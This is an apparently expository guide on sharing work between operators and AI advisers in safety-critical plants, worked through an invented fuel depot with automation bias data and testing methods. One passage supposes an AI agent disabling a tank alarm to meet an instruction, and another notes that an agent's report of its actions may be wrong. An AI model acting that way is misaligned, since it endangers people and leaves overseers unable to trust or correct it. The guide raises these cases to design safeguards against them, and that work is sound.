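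This is convincing for a driver, who can feel the tyres begin to slip, but filling a tank feels the same until petrol comes over the top. The depot therefore has to build the recovery zone itself, by keeping the alarm and trip independent of the display and recording every filling that passes the planned level. It can also show the time left at the highest possible flow, when both other depots' valves are closed. For the third depot's tank, that would be 15 minutes instead of 45, and an operator who used all 15 would still be back in time.

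### When the level stops rising

Suppose the gauge stops moving at four in the morning, 150 cubic metres below the alarm point. The depot now has an inlet flow meter and a switch that shows the valve's true position. The operator could be facing any of four situations:

| Explanation | Flow meter | Valve | Effect of closing the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge has stuck | 300 cubic metres an hour | Open | Prevents an overfill |
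| Petrol is leaking or going to another tank | 300 cubic metres an hour | Open | Cuts off the supply |
| The pipeline has stopped pumping | Zero | Open | No harm |
| The trip has closed the valve | Zero | Closed | None |

The operator can use the flow meter to tell the first two situations from the others, and does not have to tell those two from each other before acting because closing the valve is right in both. This removes most of the diagnosis, which caused nearly all the operator's failures in the THERP estimate.

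The display also gives the operator more time. At 300 cubic metres an hour, the gauge and the calculated level differ by 25 cubic metres after five minutes, which triggers the warning 25 minutes before the high-level alarm would sound. If both other depots have closed their valves, the flow is 900 cubic metres an hour and the warning comes after 1 minute 40 seconds. The trip operates after another 185 cubic metres, so the operator has about 12 minutes to respond, compared with four minutes from the alarm. With the response times assumed earlier, the chance of running out of time falls from 84 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The gain is smaller if the gauge sticks closer to the alarm point, and disappears if the flow meter has also failed.

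Once the valve is closed, the operator telephones the pipeline control room, which has to slow the pumps and warn the other depots. Someone then measures the level by hand. If the measurement matches the calculated level, the gauge was stuck, and the tank stays out of use until a technician repairs the gauge. If the measurement matches the gauge reading, the flow meter may be wrong, or petrol may have gone somewhere else, so the valve stays closed while staff check the other tanks and look for a leak.

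## Deciding what AI should do and what operators keep

The new display at the invented depot already does some of the operator's mental work by checking the gauge against the inflow. A supplier might offer the depot an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that informs, warns or recommends while a person decides. Another might offer a system that closes the valve without human approval. To compare the two, the depot has to break the operator's job into parts, because a machine can take over one part without the others.

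### Four stages of a task

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the tasks that people share with machines into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the depot, instruments gather the readings and the display does part of the analysis, but the operator chooses when to stop and presses the button.

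To describe the degree of automation, they used a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had published in 1978. On the lowest step, the person does everything. Further up, the computer lists the options, narrows them down, recommends one, carries it out once the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. On the highest steps, it acts first and may or may not inform anyone afterward.

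Replacing operator approval with a veto is a bigger change than it looks, because the system can then act while no operator is watching. At the third depot, a slow shift handover keeps the operators away from the screen for 35 minutes. A system that needs approval does nothing in that time, while one that only allows a veto goes ahead, which is fine if it is closing a valve but dangerous if it is opening one.

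Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers choose a provisional degree of automation for each stage, then check how it would affect operators' workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skill. Designers would next consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The authors accepted a high degree of automation in the first two stages if it was reliable. For risky decisions they recommended much less, except where a person would have no time to respond.

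In practice the stages are hard to separate. If an advisory system shows the operator only one option and hides the readings behind it, its analysis has determined the choice, even though the operator still presses the button.

### Fitts's list

An older approach gives each task to the operator or the machine, whichever does it better. In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list of each one's strengths for American air traffic control.

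| People do better | Machines do better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding fast, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what matters | Calculating and reasoning deductively |
| Reasoning from cases to general rules | Doing many things at once |
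| Exercising judgement | |

Part of the left-hand column is out of date. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues still divide work by relative strengths, but they assign pattern recognition to machines and leave context, ethical reasoning and adapting to new situations to people. Recalling the right fact from a huge store arguably now belongs with machines too. A company that allocates work this way has to redo the allocation whenever a better model comes out.

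In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan argued that people and machines complement each other, and that comparing them on the same scale only makes people look like poor machines. Similarly, Slater (2025) argues in *The FRAM Function as a Turing Machine* that describing both as automata leaves out how people adapt to context and attributes to machines a flexibility they don't have.

The list also doesn't account for how tasks change when they are reassigned. If software takes over a calculation, the operator has the new task of noticing when the software is wrong. And the tasks left to the operator may not make a job anyone can do well. Mussi and colleagues want the operator's functions to form a sensible role whose purpose the operator can see.

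Still, the list is a decent first guess. Nobody should rely on a tired person to close a valve within seconds. The 1951 report also urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators with the hardest cases. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators whatever they could not work out how to automate.

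Automation leaves operators two jobs, monitoring the machine and taking over from it, and makes both harder. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the process, which people build by controlling it. The operators she described would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking charge to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called to the screen by an alarm doesn't have that time.

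Checking the machine's decisions is also hard. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and uses more data than a person can, the operator can't redo its reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An automatic controller may also compensate for a growing fault until it reaches its limit, then hand the operator a process that is nearly out of control. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

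Mussi and colleagues describe how AI decision support often adds monotonous monitoring, which leaves operators less engaged. Bainbridge argued that automation had the same effect decades before current AI, drawing on psychology and industrial experience.

Suppose an automatic system at the depot makes all 200 routine stops a year, and the operator acts only when the gauge sticks. The operator then closes the valve about once in five years, under the worst conditions. If the operator instead makes the routine stops and a device handles the emergency, the operator closes the valve 200 times a year. Companies often choose the first arrangement because routine work is easier to automate, but the second is much safer.

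### Checking a claim of augmentation

Augmentation means using AI to extend what operators can perceive, work out or do, while the operators still make the decisions. Suppliers can describe almost any product this way, so buyers need to ask questions whose answers they can observe.

| Question | Augmentation | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence? | The operator can see the readings behind the advice, and those that count against it | The operator sees a verdict |
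| Who decides? | The operator has the time, information and authority to refuse, and sometimes does | Refusing takes a written explanation, so everyone clicks "accept" |
| Who can act without the other? | The operator can run the process with the AI switched off, and the AI cannot act alone | The AI acts if nobody answers |
| What happens when the AI is silent or wrong? | The display shows whether the AI is working, and other safeguards do not rely on it | A crashed adviser looks the same as one with nothing to report |

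The second question depends heavily on time. Mussi and colleagues use the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. For the tank, the deadline is the moment the trip operates, and the valve takes two minutes to close. The operator's last time to decide is therefore 10 minutes after the high-level alarm when all three depots are taking petrol, 6 minutes when two are, and 2 minutes when only this one is. An adviser that requests approval with two minutes left hardly leaves the decision to the operator. Mussi and colleagues say it is still an open question how far human oversight is feasible.

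Operators may stop checking for faults when the AI adviser raises no alarm, and this is the easiest of these problems to overlook. Suppose an adviser detects 90 of every 100 stuck gauges, and an operator who compares the gauge with the calculated level detects 80. If they check independently, together they miss 2 in 100. If the operator stops comparing because the adviser is quiet, they miss 10. Relying on a machine's advice or silence instead of checking for oneself is called automation bias, and in this example it makes missed faults five times as common.

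EASA, the European aviation regulator, uses six levels to classify AI systems. Its 2024 guidance sets them out roughly as follows.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under the person's direction and oversight | Full |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal and takes some decisions | Partial |
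| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who can step in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA calls level 1A "human augmentation", which is narrower than the definition here because an advisory system at level 1B can also pass all four checks. The 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2. The levels are useful for deciding how much evidence to demand, but they describe only the intended division of authority. If operators never have time to refuse a level 1B system's advice, it works in practice like a level 3 system, so a reviewer needs to check the shift records as well as the label.

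### Advisers in use and on trial in 2026

The most widespread AI tools in the nuclear industry deal with documents. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA (Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant) for American plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one of its two assistants answers questions using regulations, industry standards and technical reports, and the other searches incident records by meaning instead of keyword. Plants tried them for six months before the launch. A third assistant, for troubleshooting, is in development.

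Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October article from IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. Nearly all of the 94 American reactors have had the chance to bring AI into their operations this year, and most have taken it. Nuclearn, one of the suppliers, counts more than 65 American partners. Atomic Canyon, another supplier, speaks of "everyday operational use", but IEEE Spectrum notes that both companies' language models work under human supervision and are kept well away from running the plant. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, reports Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, as saying that AI will not make operating decisions in the short or the long term.

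The incident search could help operators learn from earlier incidents. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a good search tool could have found the similar incident at Davis-Besse in seconds, but the crew had no reason to search for it.

Document assistants can also affect the control room indirectly. Suppose an engineer asks one how often to test a trip, gets the interval for a different design, and copies it into the procedure. The operator then relies on an AI system's answer without knowing that AI was involved. The four checks therefore apply to the engineer too, who should open the source document before changing a procedure. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry bodies helped to develop and validate NIVA. Their involvement is reassuring about its content, but validation by a tool's own developers is weaker than an independent test.

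AI in training simulators comes closer to operators' work. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE announced in October 2026 that they would combine their products. Instructors will be able to write scenarios in ordinary language and get automatic summaries of how trainees performed. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators and tools that detect early drift in equipment or procedures. A simulator is a sensible place to start because wrong advice there may harm the training but damages nothing else.

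#### Power grids, railways and air traffic

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission company has deployed in its control room. It gives dispatchers a range of options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This design satisfies the first check and makes it a little harder to approve an option without thinking.

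Such tools are still rare. Mussi and colleagues report that grid engineers mostly explore solutions by hand and test them in simulations. They propose an assistant that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines in real time and learns from the dispatchers' feedback. Learning from operators needs care because an adviser trained on the invented depot's records might learn that the normal time to close the valve is after the high-level alarm. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also cite a design in which the assistant alerts the dispatcher in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. This is a good way to meet the fourth check, as long as the system's confidence reliably predicts its errors.

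Swiss railway dispatchers use software that tracks trains in real time and suggests alternative routes, and the German railway has an automatic dispatching assistant. Mussi and colleagues describe two arrangements that railways are exploring for rescheduling delayed trains. In one, the AI system detects problems, chooses a response and carries it out, while supervisors adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. In the other, dispatchers and the AI system each propose changes and check the other's proposals.

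Air traffic supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace, using information scattered across several systems. A proposed AI system would predict when a change is needed and show the new sectors on a map. At its lower settings, it only recommends changes. At a middle setting, called "management by consent", it makes a change once a person approves. At the highest setting, it changes the sectors without approval, and people can only revise the result afterwards.

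How much control a recommendation leaves people can depend on when it arrives. Supervisors make some sector changes an hour or two ahead and others within minutes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that with tools for planning traffic up to seven days ahead, people have ample time to review the software's suggestions. A company that wants people to make real decisions can often achieve this by having the AI produce its recommendations earlier.

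### The case for full automation

Some decisions can't be made earlier. The Iberian grid collapsed faster than dispatchers could switch equipment by hand, and the official panel recommended automatic switching. Reactors have shut themselves down automatically for decades for the same reason. In *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, Zaremba (2026) quotes the argument that AI could go further because it can process many signals at once and stop a reactor in the earliest stages of a mishap.

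Bainbridge's argument can also support removing people completely. If people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, a nominal supervisor may add little except someone to blame. Lille has run driverless metro trains since 1983, with no one in the cab as a backup.

A third argument is that people sometimes override machines that are right. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course above Überlingen, Germany. Their collision-avoidance computers told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The first crew needed a clear rule about which instruction took priority, as well as a person in charge.

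The supply of people is also a constraint. Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify controllers' ability to monitor traffic as the main limit on airspace capacity, with traffic growing by about 2 per cent a year. The American nuclear workforce is shrinking, and very small reactors may be uneconomic if each needs a full crew.

These arguments are strongest where the surroundings are controlled, the correct action is simple, and stopping is safe. A metro runs on fenced track and its trains can stop safely, but a power grid has no safe "off" state. A reactor can stop its chain reaction in seconds but still needs cooling afterwards, as the Three Mile Island accident showed.

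#### Systems that act alone

Gas-fired power stations are among the easier systems to automate. CGTN's *China commissions first smart unmanned control system* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Huaneng group commissioned a control system at a Shanghai plant that handles start-up, grid connection, changes in output and shutdown without human intervention. CGTN is a state broadcaster and the claim is the company's, but if the claim is accurate, the system has replaced the operators in all of these normal tasks.

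Nuclear examples are at an earlier stage. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University changed a reactor's power remotely, automatically and in real time, a first for the United States. Purdue's reactor is a small research machine that generates no electricity, and automatic control doesn't need AI, so the test provides little evidence about whether a learned system could handle a power station's faults.

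Opinion in the field has moved quickly. In January 2025, the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) summarised the researcher Zhao's view that the industry would not let AI "take control" of reactors. By February 2026, POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reported that Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia were working on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous, AI-driven reactor.

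404 Media describes a US energy department presentation that estimated "human intervention during normal operations" at less than five per cent. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the presentation's claims "quite concerning". The figure is hard to evaluate because five per cent could refer to time, actions or decisions. It also covers only normal operation, while the difficulty Bainbridge described arises when operation is abnormal.

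#### ADANES

China's plan for ADANES (Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System) is more ambitious. ADANES is a type of reactor that the Chinese Academy of Sciences is developing, not an AI system as Zaremba describes it, but there is a road map for using AI to design and run it. The fuel cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, so a particle accelerator drives the reaction, which dies away when the beam stops. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI road map unveiled to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems* (2026) says that this design changes the safety logic of conventional reactors but creates new problems in coupling the parts and keeping them stable for long periods.

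*我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发* (孙 and 郑, 2026) lists the road map's five layers: a common source of data, physics-based models of the plant, control of the physical system, coordination among AI agents, and continuous learning. *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (第一财经, 2026) gives the intended uses as fast simulation, control that keeps the beam stable, fault warnings, and faster safety assessment. Simulation and fault warnings could augment operators, while control and coordination would replace much of what operators do in a conventional plant.

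AI control is worth considering because the accelerator and reactor affect each other so closely that people may be too slow to keep them in balance. Stopping the beam is also a simple way to halt the chain reaction, and designers could build that protection without any AI. Operators would then not have to catch every mistake the AI controller makes, although the fuel would still need cooling.

The developers say that combining data, physics and expert knowledge resolves the conflict between opaque AI and an industry that tolerates no safety failures, but they have not yet shown this. The Institute of Modern Physics (2026) describes CiADS, the facility meant to test the concept, as still under construction, and the plan includes engineering tests and a demonstration before industrial use. Continuous learning raises a further problem, because a controller that keeps learning after its tests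 will differ somewhat from the version that passed them.

CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, reports that the AI in the control system of the new Hualong One 2.0 reactor cuts operators' daily manual work by about 30 per cent. Whether that is good depends on which tasks the AI takes over. Operators lose nothing if they no longer copy readings into a log, but they may need the practice they get from adjusting the plant by hand.

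### Permission to act

Letting an AI advise operators and letting it control equipment are separate decisions. An AI can be excellent at spotting stuck gauges without having any control over the valves, and a good record as an adviser is no reason to give it that control.

The permissions given to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, need their own limits because the agent can follow an instruction in a way nobody intended. For example, if a manager tells an agent to reduce the number of nuisance alarms, it might delay a chattering alarm, as the manager wanted, or raise the limit of the high-level alarm on a tank, which would disable a safeguard. Either change would reduce the number of alarms. The danger to people near the tank is much the same whether the agent misinterpreted the instruction or followed it too literally.

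The depot should therefore enforce the limits in its equipment and not rely on the wording of instructions:

- **Reading:** the adviser receives copies of the readings through a link that carries data in one direction only.
- **Settings:** the adviser has no access to alarm limits, the trip, or the system that monitors the adviser itself. It can propose a change, which then goes through the same formal review as any other change to the plant.
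- **Records:** the valve, alarms and control system keep their own logs, out of the adviser's reach. Nobody should accept an agent's account of its actions as the only evidence, because that account may be wrong.
- **Switching off:** the operator can disconnect the adviser at any time without stopping the process or losing a display.

If the company later wants the AI system to act, it should grant permission for one named action at a time. Permission to close the inlet valve should not include permission to reopen it.

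### Dividing the work on the tank

The depot can now go through its own tasks in this order:

1. List the tasks from what people do on real shifts, including those that no procedure mentions.
2. Split each task into gathering, analysing, choosing and acting.
3. Work out the last time to decide under the worst conditions. If a person cannot reliably meet it, find more time or let a simple, testable device act.
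4. For each remaining stage, work out what a wrong output would do, and whether anyone could notice and correct it in time.
5. Choose the simplest tool that does the job.
6. Write down what each machine may change, and block everything else.
7. Read the tasks left to the operator as one job. If it consists of watching for rare failures, go back and divide the work differently.

Step 3 changes the response to the high-level alarm. When this is the only depot taking petrol, the operator fails 86 per cent of the time unless the flow meter has given an earlier warning. The depot could let the alarm close the inlet valve automatically, which requires no AI. If this device fails 1 time in 50, the rate of overfills from a stuck gauge falls from 0.0002 to 0.00004 a year (0.2 × 0.02 × 0.01). This figure assumes that the device shares no sensor, valve or maintenance error with the trip. The device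 would also have to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems.

The missing signal from the valve to the pumps must be in place before the other depots can be protected. The operator still makes the 200 routine stops a year, so automating the emergency response takes away very little practice.

Step 5 also removes some work from the AI adviser. Nobody on the pipeline knew the total free space in the tanks, but calculating it takes only addition. If the first depot has closed its valve and the other two have room for 500 and 225 cubic metres, a flow of 900 cubic metres an hour will fill them in about 48 minutes. AI is more useful for tasks that have no simple rule, such as recognising the small irregularities that come before a gauge sticks, or forecasting how quickly each depot will empty its tanks.

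| Task | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the planned level | Gauge and flow meter | Display calculates the time left | Operator | Operator |
| Notice a failing gauge | Gauge and flow meter | Fixed 25-cubic-metre rule, with the AI adviser looking for earlier signs | Operator, who must stop if the rule is met | Operator |
| Respond to the high-level alarm | Alarm's own sensor | Fixed limit | Automatic | Automatic, and the operator can also close the valve |
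| Stop the flow at the highest permitted level | Trip's own sensor | Fixed limit | Automatic | Automatic |
| Slow the pumps when a valve closes | Switch on the valve | Fixed rule | Automatic | Automatic |
| Share the flow between depots | Levels from every depot | AI adviser forecasts the free space | Pipeline controller | Pipeline controller |
| Restart after a stop | Hand measurement, and fault records that the AI adviser finds | Operator and technician | Operator and a second person | Operator |

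The AI adviser appears in three of the seven rows, but never in the last two columns. If it fails or stops producing output, the depot loses early warnings, forecasts and a quick way to search its records, but every safeguard against an overfill still works.

Someone will eventually suggest saving a salary by letting the adviser act as the second person in the last row. The depot should refuse, because the adviser gets its readings from the same gauge and flow meter as the operator's screen, so a false reading could mislead both.

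## Testing whether operators do better with AI

The AI adviser at the invented depot checks for a gauge that has begun to stick, before the fixed 25-cubic-metre rule is triggered. A supplier can measure how many stuck gauges the software finds, but the depot's managers need to know how many the operator and the software together miss. That depends on how the operator behaves once the software is in use.

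### When two checks are worse than one

Suppose the operator alone misses 30 per cent of stuck gauges in those first minutes, and the adviser alone misses 40 per cent. If they check independently, both miss only 12 per cent (0.3 × 0.4), so even an adviser worse than the operator would more than halve the misses. But if the operator comes to rely on the adviser, and misses 90 per cent of the faults the adviser misses, the pair misses 36 per cent (0.4 × 0.9), more than the operator alone.

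Both results assume that the operator acts on every correct warning. A fuller version allows for warnings that the operator dismisses:

share missed = m × r + (1 − m) × d

Here m is the share of faults the adviser misses, r is the operator's chance of missing a fault when the adviser is silent, and d is the chance that the operator fails to act on a correct warning.

| What the operator does | r | d | Pair misses |
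|---|---|---|---|
| Checks independently and acts on every warning | 0.3 | 0 | 12% |
| Checks independently but dismisses one correct warning in ten | 0.3 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Ignores the adviser | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Relies on the adviser | 0.9 | 0 | 36% |
| Relies on the adviser but dismisses one correct warning in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 42% |

If the operator acts on every correct warning, the break-even value of r is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. So the adviser is worth having only if the operator catches more than a quarter of the faults that the adviser misses.

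Some faults are hard for both the operator and the adviser to see, which also raises r. But an operator who checks as carefully as before can't miss more than 30 per cent, even if the adviser misses all the same faults. Hard cases can therefore make an adviser useless, but the pair does worse than the operator alone only if the operator's checking gets worse. Risk analysts seldom calculate this. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, complains that they usually study human error separately from AI failure.

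### Operator alone, AI alone and both together

Testing whether operators do better with AI requires running the same cases under three conditions: the operator alone, the AI alone, and the operator with the AI. The operator-alone results are needed to tell whether the AI's advice does harm, and the AI-alone results are needed to tell whether the operator adds anything.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that reported results for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

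The result depended heavily on which one that was. In one experiment they cite, the researchers used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better than either alone where people were stronger, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

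This seems to favour the depot, whose operator misses fewer stuck gauges than the adviser does. But the depot operator first has to notice that something needs checking, and most of these experiments skip that step. Somebody who is shown a picture of a bird, for example, already knows there is a question to answer.

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that automatically collects new experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). By October 2026, it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The pattern therefore held with newer AI and an almost completely new set of studies.

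Only 171 of those results included the AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain than the first. The experiments also varied greatly, and the researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. An average over such different tasks can't predict the result at one depot, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of a supplier who has tested only two of the three conditions.

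### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning. Many omissions come from complacency, in which the operator checks less often because the machine has been right for months.

Most recent experiments measure errors of commission and find fairly low rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first judged for themselves whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25 per cent, and then saw an AI system's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. In 38 of these, or about 7 per cent of all assessments, they dropped a correct answer for a wrong one. The other 29 switches corrected a mistake, so on this measure the advice did slightly more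 harm than good. Time pressure did not make errors of commission more common, but it appeared to make them larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Again, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In the formula for the tank, their main problem was d. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only errors of commission.

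For the depot, omission matters more, because the adviser is silent on every fault it misses. An experiment reported by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999 shows how large the effect can be. Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Those without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of events, while those with an aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to prompt them about. In the terms used here, r rose from 3 to 41 per cent.

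Students in a laboratory have little at stake, though. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it used experts on tasks from their own work. The few studies that did find bias in such experts had much weaker evidence of it. Several of the other studies that found bias paid online workers to judge things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI's advice.

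That is encouraging for depots with experienced operators, but not completely reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Checking also takes effort for a tired operator watching several tanks, who may have gone years without finding a fault that the adviser missed.

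### What happens when the support fails

Automation bias is part of a more general trade-off. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They found that as the machine did more, people performed better while it worked and worse when it broke down, and they named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown. In the experiments where the machine went from analysing the situation to choosing the action, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. The last figure comes from six experiments at most, and the researchers looked for it only after seeing the data. Still, it supports the depot's decision to keep its adviser out of the last two stages of every task.

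Nearly all the participants were students, so Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators on a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), the operators tested a plant's pressure relief system using computerised procedures, which had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. Operators handled faults no worse when the procedures were more automated, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

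Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied a few months later in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that the fault in the simulator was a valve that would not close. The computerised procedures never failed, so the experiment had not tested the disputed situation, in which the automation itself fails. It also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The operators reported feeling further removed from the process as the automation increased.

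The objection about the valve is convincing. But Wickens and colleagues accept that a working support system may well help crews deal with plant faults, so the simulator result is still useful for that case. They also concede that their analysis included few professional operators and that the question remains open for real control rooms. To settle it at a particular plant, testers would have to make the adviser itself fail during the test.

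### Making the adviser wrong on purpose

Testers could present a random mix of stuck gauges and count how many the pair misses, but they would need more stuck gauges than any depot can present. Showing that an adviser raises misses from 30 to 36 per cent would take about 960 with the adviser and 960 without, at the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference).

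A smaller test uses only faults that the adviser is known to miss. If operators miss 30 per cent of these without the adviser and 90 per cent with it, about ten cases in each condition are enough to show the difference. The depot can find suitable cases by first running the adviser alone on several hundred recorded or simulated faults.

Operators who see the adviser fail repeatedly will stop trusting it, so each crew can be surprised only once. The testers therefore need about ten crews with the adviser and ten without. Each crew with the adviser should work several ordinary sessions in which the adviser performs well before it misses a fault.

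The sessions should also contain the following situations, in an order the crew cannot predict:

- **Correct warning:** the gauge sticks and the adviser reports it.
- **Silence:** the gauge sticks and the adviser reports nothing.
- **False warning:** the gauge is sound, but the adviser reports that it has stuck.
- **Wrong cause:** the gauge sticks, and the adviser attributes the steady reading to stopped pumps.
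- **Crash:** the adviser stops working in the middle of a filling while its panel looks normal.

A far larger share of warnings will be false in service than in most tests. The gauge sticks about once in 1,000 fillings. With 200 fillings a year, an adviser that finds 60 per cent of stuck gauges gives 0.12 correct warnings a year. If it also gives a false warning in 2 per cent of fillings, it gives four false warnings a year, or about 33 for each correct one. Operators who have learned this will treat a warning very differently from a crew that has just seen five real faults in an afternoon. At least some test sessions should therefore be long and uneventful.

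#### Right once and right every time

An AI system may also give different answers to almost the same question. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a question as correct only if a model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try, the average fell to 86 per cent. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

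The depot can replay each recorded fault 20 times, with small changes in flow, starting level and background noise, and count the faults for which the adviser detects all 20 variants. The crew test can use any missed variants as cases where the adviser gives no warning.

Some test platforms already generate variants of each case. *AIRHILT* (2025) presents a free simulation environment for testing AI assistants in aviation with pilots and controllers. Researchers can vary the noise, visibility and traffic in its six families of conflict scenarios. The European project AI4REALNET has written a protocol for grids, railways and air traffic, with 12 scenarios and 62 indicators. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the protocol includes software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, and procedures for measuring workload and trust.

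### Integrated system validation

Nuclear regulators have long faced a similar problem with new control rooms, where a crew can fail even when every display has passed its own test. The American regulator's guide for reviewing such designs, NUREG-0711, calls for integrated system validation. In this test, crews run realistic scenarios on a simulator to show that people, procedures, software and equipment together meet the plant's safety requirements.

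The 2012 edition sets conditions that would suit an AI adviser well:

1. **Choose the scenarios by a stated method.** They have to include normal work, accidents, failed instruments and failed displays, as well as conditions known to make work hard, such as high workload.
2. **Use a faithful simulator.** The screens, the information and the speed at which the plant responds should match the real control room.
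3. **Use the people who will do the job.** Licensed operators take part, not trainers or engineers. Nobody should come from the design team, and the company may not pick only its best crews.
4. **Measure several things at once.** These include what happens to the plant, how well the crew does its tasks, what the crew understands about the situation, and workload.
5. **Set the pass marks beforehand.** If a crew fails one of these, the designers have to find and resolve the cause before the regulator accepts the design.

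A hopeful buyer will be most tempted to skip the fifth condition. Without pass marks, a company can usually find some measure on which its new adviser did well.

For the depot, the measures could look like this:

| Measure | How to record it | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of stuck gauges found before the 25-cubic-metre rule reacts, and share of false warnings accepted | Fewer misses than the operator alone, including when the adviser is silent |
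| Time | Minutes from the fault until the valve is shut | Valve shut before the trip operates, in every session |
| Workload | Questionnaire after each session, and tasks the operator drops | No worse than without the adviser |
| Recovery | Minutes from wrong advice until the operator rejects it and the tank is safe | Tank safe without help from the testers |

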